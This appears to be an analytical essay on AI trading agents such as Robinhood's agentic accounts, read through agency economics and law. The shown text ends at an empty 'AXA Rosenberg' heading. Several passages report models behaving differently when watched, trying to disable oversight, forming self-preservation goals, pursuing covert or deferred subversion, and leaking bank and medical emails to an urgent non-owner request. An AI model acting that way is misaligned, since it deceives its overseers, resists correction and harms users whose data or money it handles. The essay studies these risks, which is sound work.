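# Automated Trading and Advisory Systems as Delegated Agents: Principal-Agent Problems in AI Execution

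## Trading and advice handed to machines, and the economics of agency

A principal-agent problem can arise whenever one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, and leaves the agent some discretion. The agent may have different goals from the principal or be less capable than it seemed, and the principal often cannot tell. Economists developed the idea for shareholders and managers, landlords and tenants, and insurers and policyholders. It fits investing well, since clients have long relied on brokers to trade for them and on advisers and fund managers to choose what to hold. A good deal of financial regulation exists because some of those agents put their own interests first.

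Software does a growing share of this work. Institutions have used programs to trade large orders since the 1990s, and online services have managed portfolios by formula since about 2010. In 2026 several retail brokers began letting customers connect a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to a brokerage account, where it can choose investments and place orders.

Brokers and AI companies call such software an "agent", meaning a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. Economists use the word for whoever acts for a principal with some discretion. That might be the language-model agent or the company that runs it, and calling the software an agent doesn't establish which.

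### What each kind of system may decide

An execution algorithm decides how to trade. Suppose a pension fund has already chosen to buy 500,000 shares of a company. One huge order would push the price up against the fund, so a program splits it into hundreds of small orders and spreads them over the day. A common target is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of the day's trades with each trade weighted by its size:

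$$\text{VWAP}=\frac{\sum_i p_i v_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the price of trade $i$ and $v_i$ is the number of shares in it. If 12% of a normal day's volume falls in the first half hour, the program tries to buy about 60,000 shares in that time. It chooses the time, size, price and trading venue of each small order, but it cannot switch to a different company or stop at 300,000 shares because the price is too high.

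A robo-adviser uses a fixed method to decide what a client holds. The client fills in a questionnaire about age, income, plans and tolerance for losses. The program turns the answers into a risk score and matches the score to one of a few model portfolios, usually made up of low-fee index funds. It then rebalances the portfolio over time. If the target is 60% shares and 40% bonds, with a tolerance of five percentage points, and shares rise to 66% of the portfolio, the program sells shares until they are back at 60%. People at the firm chose the portfolios, the scoring and the tolerance, and the same answers produce the same portfolio every time.

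A language-model agent can decide what to trade, when and how. For example, a sample instruction in *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the American retail broker Robinhood, asks for a portfolio of little-known companies across the AI supply chain, based on news and industry reports. The model has to decide which companies qualify, because neither the broker nor the model developer wrote a rule for that, and it also has to choose the weights and timing. Two runs of the same instruction may well produce different portfolios.

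Technology sets the maximum discretion a system can have, but its actual discretion depends on its mandate, the instructions and limits within which it may act. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, gives "Buy $200 of Ford stock" as a simple task for Robinhood's newest software. A language model carrying out that instruction has less to decide than the pension fund's VWAP program.

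*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) instead distinguishes three generations (algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic finance) by how much of the workflow each automates, from narrow rules and predictions to the whole process of gathering information, reasoning, forming a strategy and executing it. That classification suits a history of the technology, but decision rights matter more for questions of agency. An execution algorithm that learned its timing from data is still an execution algorithm, because the training did not widen what it may decide.

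### One order, from instruction to settlement

Another of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of ROAR (the ticker in its examples) each time the price falls 2% or more in a day.

The client types this into an AI platform such as Claude Desktop, ChatGPT, Cursor or Grok. The platform passes the text to a model, which normally runs on servers that the model developer owns or rents. A language model runs only when it receives a request, so something has to start it at intervals to check the price. The setup can be simple. The Hindustan Times, carrying a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026, describes a Robinhood customer, Colin Edsman, whose Claude agents work from a laptop on his kitchen table. One scans the market and another checks open positions before each day's close.

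To get the price, the model writes a structured request, which the platform sends to Robinhood's server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside services. The client has already authorised this connection, which lets the software read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the client's Robinhood accounts. But it can trade only in one dedicated account, with whatever money the client has moved there. The model may also use outside news or data services at this stage.

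Suppose ROAR is down 2.3%. The model writes an order to buy $100 of ROAR at the market price. The instruction did not specify an order type, so the model chose one.

Clients can sometimes review an agent's trades before they are made. When it opened to outside agents in May, Robinhood (2026) promised that they would preview orders with clients "when appropriate". According to its help page, an agent can trade without confirmation if the client has told it not to ask. The check on an outside agent therefore seems to depend on the client's instructions to that same agent. Robinhood has since built agents into its own app, and it says that approval of each trade is on by default for these agents and that the client can change the setting at any time (Robinhood, 2026).

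The order then reaches Robinhood Financial, the registered broker-dealer. American retail brokers pass most of their customers' share orders to wholesale market makers, often for a payment, and send the rest to exchanges. The market maker typically sells the shares from its own inventory at a price set by its programs. Robinhood Securities, a sister company, clears the trade, which means it confirms the terms and makes sure that money and shares change hands. The industry's central clearing house nets each firm's purchases against its sales, and the central depository records the new ownership one business day later.

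A trade of $100 of stock therefore involves a client, an AI platform and model developer (sometimes two companies), perhaps a data vendor, a broker, a market maker, a clearing firm, a clearing house and a depository. The in-app version involves slightly fewer parties because Robinhood supplies the interface and the connection itself, but the model still comes from another company. In the demonstration Roberts describes, the customer could choose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol, or Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

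### How far this had gone by late 2026

Moomoo, a trading platform, opened to language-model agents in April 2026. Robinhood followed on 27 May, at first for shares only. Roberts names eToro, Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase as firms that also let customers connect their own agents through MCP, and the Hindustan Times adds Webull. Connecting an outside agent takes some confidence with computers, at least on Robinhood, where connecting ChatGPT, for example, starts with turning on a developer mode.

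On 29 September Robinhood announced its own agents for everyone else. These work inside the app, where the customer names an agent, opens a dedicated account and picks a model. A feature called Loops, which would run a strategy repeatedly around the clock, was not yet available. On the company's 27 October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said customers could now trade this way in the app, though he called the in-app tools early.

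In September Robinhood said that over 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts reports the second number as transactions, but a tool use can be a price or balance check as well as an order. The number averages about 200 uses per account per day, which is plausible for software that keeps checking the market but hardly plausible as a count of trades.

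Agentic accounts hold little money so far. Tenev said they held more than $250 million, according to the Chinese transcript of the October call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Robinhood (2026) reported 28.9 million funded customers and $383 billion on the platform at the end of that month. So about one customer in 200 had opened an agentic account, and these accounts held less than 0.1% of the platform's assets. The average account held around $1,700, probably less if the number of accounts kept growing in October, compared with roughly $13,000 per customer across the platform. Most of these customers appear to be experimenting with money they can afford to lose.

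Agents' share of trading could rise much faster than their share of assets, because a program that watches prices all day can turn over a small account many times. Neil McDonald, who runs Moomoo's American business and has a commercial interest in selling the service, told the Journal that agents could execute about 20% of the broker's volume by the end of 2026.

Professional traders are more cautious. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts*, reported in November that they expect to stay in work for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have a stake in that answer, but it agrees with the view of Gong, who has no trading job to protect. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with AI as a supervised co-pilot, a monitor or a constrained execution module inside a process that people run.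 If both are right, amateurs are handing over more discretion than professionals are willing to.

### Principal, agent and the cost of delegation

The principal is the party for whom the task is done and who bears the result, here Edsman or the pension fund. The agent is harder to identify. Robinhood classes the agentic account as self-directed and treats every investment decision in it, and any loss, as the customer's. Its product page for the new agents, *Put institutional power to work*, states that the company does not control, supervise, monitor or audit third-party AI agents. Roberts gives the company's view that hosting them is not financial advice, and that acting on their suggestions is like acting on something from the internet or a friend. That view concerns legal duties, whereas the economic definition of an agent depends only on who exercises discretion on the client's behalf.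 A client who asks for little-known AI suppliers and then goes to bed is not exercising that discretion when the suppliers are chosen.

Two kinds of ignorance on the principal's side cause most of the harm. One is ignorance of hidden action, which insurers call moral hazard and which means conduct after the agreement that the principal cannot observe. For example, a fund manager promises daily research but does it once a week. The client sees only returns, which depend on luck as well as effort, so a 4% loss in March is compatible with excellent work. Hidden action harms the client when the agent gains from departing from what was agreed and the results do not reveal it.

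Hidden quality, or adverse selection, concerns traits that the principal cannot observe before choosing the agent. Of two managers with equally good records, one may be skilled and the other lucky. The problem can arise without any conflict of interest during the work, because an honest and hard-working agent can still be bad at the job. A principal therefore wants tests, references or a warranty before signing, whereas the remedies for hidden action, such as inspection or pay that depends on results, apply afterwards.

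FINRA, which regulates American brokers, has described several of these problems without using economists' terms. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* summarises FINRA's 2026 supervisory report, which treats AI agents as a new area of risk. Its concerns include agents that act without human approval or beyond what the user intended, agents whose decisions are hard to follow, and general-purpose agents that lack the knowledge for complex financial tasks. The last is a problem of hidden quality, while the others concern what a client can see or control once the work has begun.

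The standard account of what delegation costs comes from Michael Jensen and William Meckling, whose *Theory of the Firm* (1976) asked, among other things, why a manager who owns only part of a company runs it differently from one who owns it all. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages someone to perform a service on the principal's behalf and gives up some decision-making authority in doing so. Its cost has three components:

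$$\text{agency cost}=M+B+R$$

$M$ is what the principal spends on monitoring, including the effort of setting rules and limits. $B$ is what the agent spends on bonding, which guarantees that it will not harm the principal or ensures compensation if it does. $R$, the residual loss, is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would have served the principal best. The sum excludes the agent's ordinary pay, which is the price of the service.

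In a hypothetical example of how the parts trade off, a client puts $10,000 into an account that a system manages. Trades chosen perfectly for her would earn $700 in a year. If she never reviews the system's trades, it trades too often and earns $500. Reviewing them takes her twenty minutes, which she values at $5. The provider pays $10 per client for an outside audit and adds that to its fee.

| Client's reviews | Monitoring | Bonding | Residual loss | Agency cost |
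|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 | $200 | $210 |
| Monthly | $60 | $10 | $70 | $140 |
| Weekly | $260 | $10 | $20 | $290 |

Monthly reviews are best. They leave $70 of bad trading uncorrected, but catching most of that would cost her another $200 in time and save only $50. Some remaining loss therefore doesn't prove that anyone set up the arrangement badly. She keeps $560 after agency costs, before any other fees. If an index fund would have earned $600 with no reviewing, she should have bought that instead.

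### Why clients delegate anyway

Delegation is worthwhile when the agent's time costs less than the principal's, or when the agent has knowledge or abilities the principal lacks. A client who spent two hours a week on that $10,000 account, at the same $15 an hour, would spend $1,560 worth of time a year to earn at most $700. Software that watches the market all night costs far less. But the principal's lack of time or skill also makes the agent hard to check, because reviewing trades takes hours too, and it is difficult to judge a program that reads options data without being able to read the data oneself.

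Superior skill has the weakest support of the possible reasons. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old customer of Public, told the Journal that an agent which follows large options trades had helped take his account from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. One account over a few months is weak evidence, and a newspaper is more likely to hear from people who made money. The Hindustan Times also cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which AI models, asked for a general investment strategy, favoured concentrated portfolios, highly valued shares and companies with heavy media coverage, and did not appear to beat passive benchmarks. Fees for extra services can also cancel out a small gain. Most of the data services that Robinhood offers alongside its agents cost $10 a month after a free trial, or $120 a year, which is about 7% of a $1,700 account.

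Several users mention self-control, a benefit that, like saving time, does not depend on beating the market. Angel Gutierrez, a full-time options trader, built an agent to decide when he should sell, and called it "a software version of me with no emotions". He knows how to trade but wants protection from his own judgement in the heat of the moment, so he writes the instructions while calm and the program carries them out. Robinhood's default safeguard, which requires clients to approve every trade, conflicts with that motive because the client must again decide in the moment whether to sell.

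## Whether a trading system can itself be an agent

Economists, lawyers and computer scientists all use the word "agent", and a system can fit one of their definitions without fitting the others.

The economists' definition is the broadest and covers even a company's directors, who run the business on behalf of its shareholders. The legal definition is narrower. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that courts widely rely on, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Directors are not the shareholders' agents under this definition, largely because shareholders cannot give them orders.

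Computer scientists define an agent by how it behaves, regardless of whom it serves. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes a standard AI textbook that defines an agent as "just something that acts" but adds that a computer agent should also operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over time, adapt and pursue goals. A program that plays chess against itself for hours arguably meets that definition, even though it has no principal.

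The legal and technical ideas of agency overlap. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), lawyers and computer scientists both recognise that instructions are never complete, and both have worked out ways to make an agent do what its principal wants and no more. But computer scientists have said much less about loyalty and about the third parties who deal with an agent, both of which are central to the law.

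The economic sense of "agent" matters for predicting what will go wrong, and the legal sense matters for predicting what a court will do about it. Brokers use the software sense in their advertising, but whether a system is an agent in that sense doesn't determine either outcome.

### Four premises and three systems

The case for applying agency theory to a trading system has four premises: the system acts for someone else, it has discretion, the principal cannot fully observe it, and its goals may differ from the principal's. The first two make the system an agent, and the last two create the principal-agent problem.

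All three kinds of system act for someone else, whether a pension fund or a private client.

It is harder to establish whether a trading system has discretion. An execution algorithm can place hundreds of orders a day without exercising any. If it buys 60,000 shares in the first half hour because its rule allots 12% of the order to that period, a programmer made the choice and the program did the multiplication. The same is true of a robo-adviser that sells shares when they pass 65% of the portfolio. A fair test is whether someone who had read the rules could have predicted the choice. They could for these programs, but not for a language model that has to find little-known companies in the AI supply chain, because there is no rule to read. An execution algorithm that learned its timing from data falls in between, because its range of choices is narrow but no person made the individual choices.

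Principals also differ in what they can observe. The pension fund can get a record of every small order but usually not the broker's code. The broker can read the code and rerun it on the day's data. A fixed program may therefore be opaque to the client but not to the firm that runs it, and the conduct hidden from the client is the firm's.

Even the firm has trouble seeing what information a language model used and how it reached its answer. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that agents receive information for their task that the principal does not automatically get, and that a fully informed principal would have to obtain and process every tool call, retrieved document and reasoning step. A human principal may need longer for that than the task itself would have taken. The principal cannot rely on the model's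 written reasoning as a shortcut, because it is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

The last premise is about goals. A VWAP program has a target, which may be wrong for the client. Suppose good news comes out in the morning and the price climbs 6% over the day. The program keeps buying in line with volume and meets its target, but the fund would rather have bought early. The loss is real, but it comes from a person's choice of target.

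Training can also leave a system with a goal that differs from its training objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) gives the example of a system trained to maximise risk-adjusted returns on data from decades of falling interest rates. Long-dated bonds gain when rates fall, so holding them was the right policy throughout training, and the system may end up pursuing that policy as its goal. When rates rise, it competently goes on holding long-dated bonds, although this no longer earns the returns it was trained to earn. Researchers call this inner misalignment, as distinct from outer misalignment, in which people set the wrong training objective.

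His example fits a system that learned by maximising a score better than it fits a language model. For language models, the evidence comes mostly from tests that researchers built to provoke bad behaviour. In these tests, some models complied differently when they appeared to be under observation, or tried to switch off their oversight. Rauba and colleagues take such results to show that models acquire goals of their own. Brunnermeier takes them to show that the behaviour is possible under those conditions, but not how common it is in ordinary use. I think his reading is safer, but the premise doesn't depend on models having secret goals.

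A habit picked up in training is enough to make a trading system's choices differ from what its client wants. In one working paper, AI models favoured companies with heavy media coverage, a preference few clients would have asked for.

The fixed algorithm and the robo-adviser therefore act for someone but decide very little. The language-model agent meets all four premises, though the evidence is weakest for the premise about goals.

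### Software that wants nothing

One objection to calling a trading system an agent is that agents in economics textbooks shirk because they dislike effort and want money, and software does neither. On this view, the real agents are the people behind the program, such as the programmers, the broker and the model developer, and calling the program an agent lets them avoid responsibility.

Kolt thinks that AI agents do raise agency problems, but he concedes that there is only limited, though growing, evidence that they pursue their own interests. Self-interest is the main cause of problems with human agents, whereas AI agents often fail because they lack competence.

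The objection succeeds for fixed programs. If a robo-adviser trades too often, somebody set its tolerance too narrow, and that person's reasons are the ones to examine.

A language model doesn't need motives to cause the losses that agency theory describes. Jensen and Meckling define residual loss as what the principal loses when the agent's decisions differ from the best ones, whatever the reason. A client's $200 loss from excessive trading therefore counts the same whether greed or a quirk of training caused it. Software can even behave disloyally without a motive. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes a test in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and similar information after someone other than their owner presented the request as urgent. A human assistant might do that for a bribe, but the software did it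 because a model has no secure way to verify who its user is and processes instructions and documents in the same way. A trading agent that reads news pages and can place orders has the same weakness.

Not every faulty tool is an agent. A broken thermometer can cost its owner money, but it makes no choices on the owner's behalf. The objection is still right about remedies, since a principal cannot correct a quirk of training by offering a bonus.

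### Client, manager, system

There is also often a chain of agents, rather than the single agent the objection assumes. When a client hires a manager who uses a system to choose or place trades, the manager is both the client's agent and the system's principal. The manager so keeps every existing duty and also has to choose the system, write its mandate and check its work.

The law calls the person at the bottom of such a chain a subagent. The Restatement, as Kolt quotes it, defines a subagent as someone an agent appoints to do part of the agent's job, and for whose conduct the agent answers to the principal. An agent may normally appoint a subagent only in an emergency or if it reasonably believes that the principal consents. A program cannot literally be a subagent if it isn't a legal person, but the same allocation of responsibility works well for programs.

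Losses can arise between client and manager or between manager and system. Suppose a manager who earns a commission on each trade narrows a portfolio's rebalancing tolerance from five percentage points to one, so the program trades more often. The program follows its instructions exactly, which gives the client no protection against a manager's bad instructions, and the whole loss arises between client and manager. Now suppose a loyal manager asks a language model for companies with little debt, and the model picks one that has just taken out an enormous loan. This problem starts between manager and system, although the manager may also have been careless in not checking.

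A self-directed account like Robinhood's has no manager. The client instructs the system directly, and so takes on the supervision a professional would otherwise do, usually with less time and knowledge.

Cheong and colleagues point out that the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who built the application and the user all shape an AI system's behaviour. None of them alone fits the legal role of agent, and the user has no contract with most of the others. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests a system may serve while its user believes that he alone controls it.

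The chain of delegation can also extend below the AI system. Rauba and colleagues analyse systems in which one language model divides up a task, gives the parts to other models and combines their answers. The supervising model is then a principal and has some of the same difficulties as a human one. It can read faster than a person, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and models tend to lose track of information in very long texts.

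### Whether delegating to AI differs in kind

In his paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium in August 2026, Brunnermeier argues that the modest adjustments made to the standard theory so far miss a problem that AI may create. In ordinary agency problems, he argues, the two sides know different facts but describe the world in the same terms. For example, a fund manager who skips his research is hiding something the client would understand at once if she heard about it. An AI system, however, may act on categories that nobody can translate into human terms. Brunnermeier calls the resulting imbalance asymmetric understanding.

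The definition rests on an account of what it is to understand something, always relative to a question. Let $M$ be someone's picture of the world and $a(M,i)$ the answer it gives under some change of conditions $i$. The person understands if, for every correct and more detailed picture $M'$, and every change $i$ that the question covers,

$$\lVert a(M,i)-a(M',i)\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference that doesn't matter. In other words, further correct detail would not change the answer enough to care about. Aspirin went on sale in 1899 and scientists explained its mechanism only in 1971, but the explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it. For the purpose of prescribing, they had understood it already.

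Understanding is asymmetric for a given class of questions when one side understands, in this sense, how the other will respond, while the other's best available picture of the first side systematically misreads it. The client who told an agent to buy $100 of ROAR whenever it falls 2% in a day pictures the agent as following that one rule, and on most days she predicts it correctly. If the agent would stop buying after reading a rumour of bankruptcy, her picture is wrong about what happens in a crash. For the understanding to be asymmetric, the agent would also have to understand her, for instance by anticipating which orders she will approve without reading them.

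Brunnermeier applies this second condition narrowly. An erratic black box does not meet it because it understands nothing, and two trading systems that cannot interpret each other do not meet it because neither understands more than the other. The asymmetry can also be temporary. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake, but they later worked out its logic.

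He then describes how AI systems differ from the standard principal-agent problem. The standard agent hides an action or a trait, but in an AI system the decision rule itself is hidden. Human agents shirk because their incentives differ from the principal's, while an AI system goes wrong because the people who specified its reward left something out. Auditing a human agent also produces evidence the principal can interpret, which is harder to get from a system whose decisions can't be explained.

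His remaining difference concerns what agents report about themselves. According to the revelation principle in economics, whatever a principal can achieve with some set of rules, she can also achieve with rules under which agents do best by telling the truth about themselves. For example, an investor might offer fund managers either a flat fee or a share of profits, with terms set so that only skilled managers prefer the share. She could equally ask each manager whether he is skilled and give him the contract he would have chosen, and he would have no reason to lie. Brunnermeier says that an AI system has no such private trait to draw out. Its explanations of itself come from the same opaque process that made the decision, and it has no incentive to make them true.

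Rauba and colleagues take nearly the opposite position and apply the standard theory directly. They treat a model that secretly acts against its principal ("covert subversion") as a case of hidden action, and one that behaves well until it has gained trust and later exploits it ("deferred subversion") as a case of hidden quality. They consider these terms, coined by AI researchers, unnecessary. The theory separates hidden quality from hidden action by whether the problem arises before or after the contract is made, and they admit it is unclear what it would mean for a person and a model to make a contract. They propose the model's public release as the nearest equivalent. For an individual investor, the moment of connecting the model to the account would work at least as well.

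Their main reason for keeping the old theory is that it comes with remedies, which they illustrate with a gold mine. The owner cannot see whether a worker makes an effort. Effort raises the chance of finding $2,000 of gold from one third to two thirds, and otherwise the mine yields $500. On a fixed wage the worker slacks, and the owner expects $1,000. If the owner promises $100 for a find, which is just enough to make effort worthwhile, expected profit rises to

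$$\tfrac{2}{3}(2000-100)+\tfrac{1}{3}(500)\approx 1433$$

Nothing in an account traded by a language model corresponds to that $100. In the general theory, as Rauba and colleagues present it, the principal can set a rule that limits which outcomes can happen and a rule that assigns payments. A client can easily limit outcomes by putting only $1,700 in the account or forbidding options trading, but she cannot pay the model. The closest thing to payment is the reward used to train the model, but the developer sets that before the client arrives, and the paper says that training rewards have not stopped models from developing goals of self-preservation.

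Kolt also doubts the usual remedies, though he says only that they "might not" work. Pay can't motivate a system that doesn't value money, and a system built to seek money for itself would have the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Monitoring is costly when a system works faster than people can follow, and it is somewhat circular to ask people to check a machine they bought because it outperforms them. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they may fail in the same ways. Fines and disgrace don't deter software that has no assets or reputation to lose. The remaining remedy is dismissal, and a retail client can easily disconnect an agent, but this only stops its next trade and has no deterrent effect.

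On monitoring, though, Brunnermeier's contrast seems too strong for trading. The account statement shows what the agent bought, when and at what price, and a client can understand "40 shares at $2.50" without understanding a neural network. It doesn't show the agent's reasons, which the client needs to predict the next trade. Reasons are easier to test in software than in a human manager, who can't repeat a past decision with one fact changed. A tester can give a model the same instruction with a different company name and see whether it still buys. Brunnermeier recommends varying the inputs in this way to check a model's explanations, but he notes that a model able to recognise a test may behave differently once the test is over.

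He calls his policy implications "speculative", concentrates on extreme scenarios (most of them about whole markets and central banks), and thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh the risks. He leaves it to future research to find where asymmetric understanding arises and measure it. Until someone shows that a trading agent understands its client better than the client does, the standard theory describes these accounts well enough, except that payment is not an available remedy. The disagreement matters less in practice because a cap on the money in the account works whether or not anyone can explain the model.

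### Why the law says no

According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs are at present instruments of the people who use them. This is because only a person can hold either role. Companies and governments count as persons because they can have rights and obligations of their own, but software cannot. Legally, then, an order that Claude places in a client's account is the client's order, much as if she had sent it by fax.

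Kolt notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology changes, and that the comment has thin support, citing only one article, from 2000. Legal scholars disagree about whether software can be an agent. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already expects agents to be intelligent, to use discretion and sometimes to defy instructions, a description that fits the new software fairly well. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that a relationship between a person and a bot would be unrecognisable as one of principal and agent.

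Simon Chesterman has a more practical worry about treating programs as legal agents. A principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, so a client might be able to disown the trades in which the system overstepped its instructions. The firm on the other side would then have a claim only against the software. Treating the program as an instrument avoids this problem, even if one objects to how that approach divides the damages.

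Treating a trading system as an instrument makes it harder to apply the many legal rules that depend on what somebody knew or intended, because an instrument has no knowledge or intent. Courts therefore have to decide whose knowledge or intent counts.

### Whose knowledge counts

The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded, and each company used algorithms it had written itself. B2C2's program traded Bitcoin and Ether at unprecedented exchange rates, and Quoine reversed the trades without B2C2's consent. One of Quoine's defences was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. But no person was thinking about these trades when they were made, so a judge could not ask what each side had in mind, as in a deal between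 two people.

The majority asked instead what B2C2's programmer knew. The law firm RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that an algorithm generally does only what its programmer told it to do, so the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. WongPartnership's note, *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, gives the test as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that. The lower court had considered only his state of mind when he wrote the software. The Court of Appeal extended the period up to the moment of the contract, so a programmer who later learns of a problem and leaves the program running cannot rely on his earlier innocence.

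The Asia Law Network reports that B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, had no actual knowledge of any mistake. The court also found that the supposed mistake concerned how the platform operated, which the doctrine of mistake does not cover. A majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

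The reasoning in *Quoine* was for deterministic algorithms, which always produce the same output from the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses systems outside that reasoning, whose output can vary and whose workings are a black box. The rule in *Quoine* works because a programmer could follow how his choices lead to a trade. He cannot do so when a model chooses its own trades, even if the model is deterministic. A neural network with all randomness switched off gives the same answer every time, but its developer still could not have worked out a particular trade from its parameters.

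Suppose a language-model agent sells ROAR at ten times the market price to a program with a faulty data feed. The engineers who trained the model had never heard of ROAR, the broker only passed on the order, and the client, who had written "sell if you can get a good price", was asleep. The model may even have written in its log that the buyer must have made an error. Under a strict application of the rule, the sale stands because no person knew of the error, though it might not stand if a human trader had had the same thought as the model.

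The law could treat what the system registered as the client's knowledge, as it generally does with what a human agent knows. But that would make the system a legal agent, which the Restatement rejects, and Kolt notes that how to determine what a model "knows" is still an open scientific question. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom he cites, suggest objective standards for software that has no intentions, which would mean comparing its conduct with what the law expects of a reasonable person.

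The part of *Quoine* that holds up best is probably the "should have known" standard, applied to whoever started the agent and could have monitored it. If courts looked only at actual knowledge, a careless client who had switched off approvals could plead ignorance of an absurd price, while a client who approved each order could not. That would give everyone who uses these systems a reason not to monitor them.

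## Hidden effort by the firm behind the system

The firm that runs a trading program can shirk, even though the software itself doesn't. The firm has to test the program before it handles money, keep its data up to date, find and fix faults, and supervise the employees who can change the code. This work costs the firm money and clients see almost none of it, so neglecting it is a form of hidden action.

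### The best share when effort is hidden

The usual remedy is to pay for results, and economists have worked out how far that should go. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem Bengt Holmström posed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). A principal chooses a rule for paying her agent. The agent must prefer the job to his alternatives, and he will supply the effort that suits him best under that rule. If she could observe his effort, she would write it into the contract.

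In the simplest version, output is effort plus luck:

$$x=e+\varepsilon$$

Luck, $\varepsilon$, averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. The agent receives a fixed fee $a$ plus a share $b$ of output. Effort costs him $\tfrac{c}{2}e^2$, so each extra unit costs more than the last. He also dislikes risk, and $r$ measures how much. His pay has variance $b^2\sigma^2$, so the job is worth

$$a+be-\tfrac{c}{2}e^2-\tfrac{r}{2}b^2\sigma^2$$

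to him. One more unit of effort earns him $b$ and costs him $ce$, so he stops at $e=b/c$. The fixed fee has no influence on his effort.

Suppose the principal doesn't mind risk. Adding her side to his cancels the payments between them and leaves the total surplus:

$$S(b)=\frac{b}{c}-\frac{b^2}{2c}-\frac{r}{2}b^2\sigma^2$$

She can set the fee just high enough for him to accept, which leaves the whole surplus with her, so she wants the share that makes it largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-b)/c=rb\sigma^2$, and therefore

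$$b=\frac{1}{1+rc\sigma^2}$$

When $r=2$, $c=1$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the best share is one third, the agent's effort is also one third, and the surplus is $\tfrac13-\tfrac1{18}-\tfrac19=\tfrac16$. If effort were observable, the principal would ask for $e=1$, pay a flat fee and bear all the risk herself, and the surplus would be $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. Hidden effort therefore reduces the surplus by two thirds. Giving the agent the whole output would raise his effort to 1, but compensating him for the risk would reduce the surplus to $-\tfrac12$, which is worse than having no contract.

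If better measurement cuts the variance of luck to a quarter of its original value, the best share rises to two thirds and the surplus doubles to one third. The principal should be willing to pay up to one sixth for that improvement.

Holmström argues that a contract should use a signal if it carries information about effort that output doesn't. The agent need not be able to influence the signal. A fund manager has no control over the market's return, but subtracting it from his own removes the market's share of luck from the measure. If the market accounts for three quarters of the variance, the subtraction reduces $\sigma^2$ from 1 to $1/4$. For a provider of trading software, useful signals might include its test records, how quickly it fixes faults, and whether portfolios stay within the risk limits it promised.

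The formula also predicts that agents in noisier jobs get smaller shares, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), Canice Prendergast found only weak support for it in studies of agents such as executives and sharecroppers. His explanation, which fits investment management fairly well, is that principals in uncertain conditions leave more decisions to the agent and then have little except results to base pay on.

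### Why fund managers can undo the incentive

A share of returns has a further weakness when the agent also decides how much to invest. Neal Stoughton analysed this in *Moral Hazard and the Portfolio Management Problem* (1993). Here the manager's effort is research, which improves his forecast of how much a risky asset will earn above a safe one. Suppose he expects a gain of $\mu$ per dollar with variance $v$, and he invests $\theta$ dollars. His share of the profit is worth

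$$b\theta\mu-\tfrac{r}{2}b^2\theta^2v$$

to him, and the position that maximises it is

$$\theta=\frac{\mu}{rbv}$$

His personal stake in the asset is $b\theta=\mu/(rv)$, and the share $b$ has dropped out.

For example, a manager who receives 10% of the returns might put $10 million of a client's money into a stock, which gives him a personal stake of $1 million. The client doubles the manager's share to 20%, hoping he will do more research. The manager then cuts the position to $5 million, which brings his stake back to $1 million. He gains as much from a good forecast as before, so he does the same amount of research, and the client's position is half as large.

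The argument applies only if the manager can choose the size of his positions. A client can fix the sizes, but then the manager can't invest more when his research is unusually strong, which is part of what she pays him for. Stoughton found that pay with a squared term can overcome the lack of effort. Automation alone doesn't remove the freedom to choose position sizes, because someone at the firm still sets that parameter.

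Most retail clients couldn't use such contracts anyway, since American law generally forbids advisers to charge them a share of their gains. Advisers usually charge a percentage of assets instead. At half a percent, a fault that costs a client $1,000 costs the firm $5 a year in fees. The fear of losing dissatisfied clients is a stronger incentive, but it also gives the firm a reason to hide any fault it finds.

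### AXA Rosenberg

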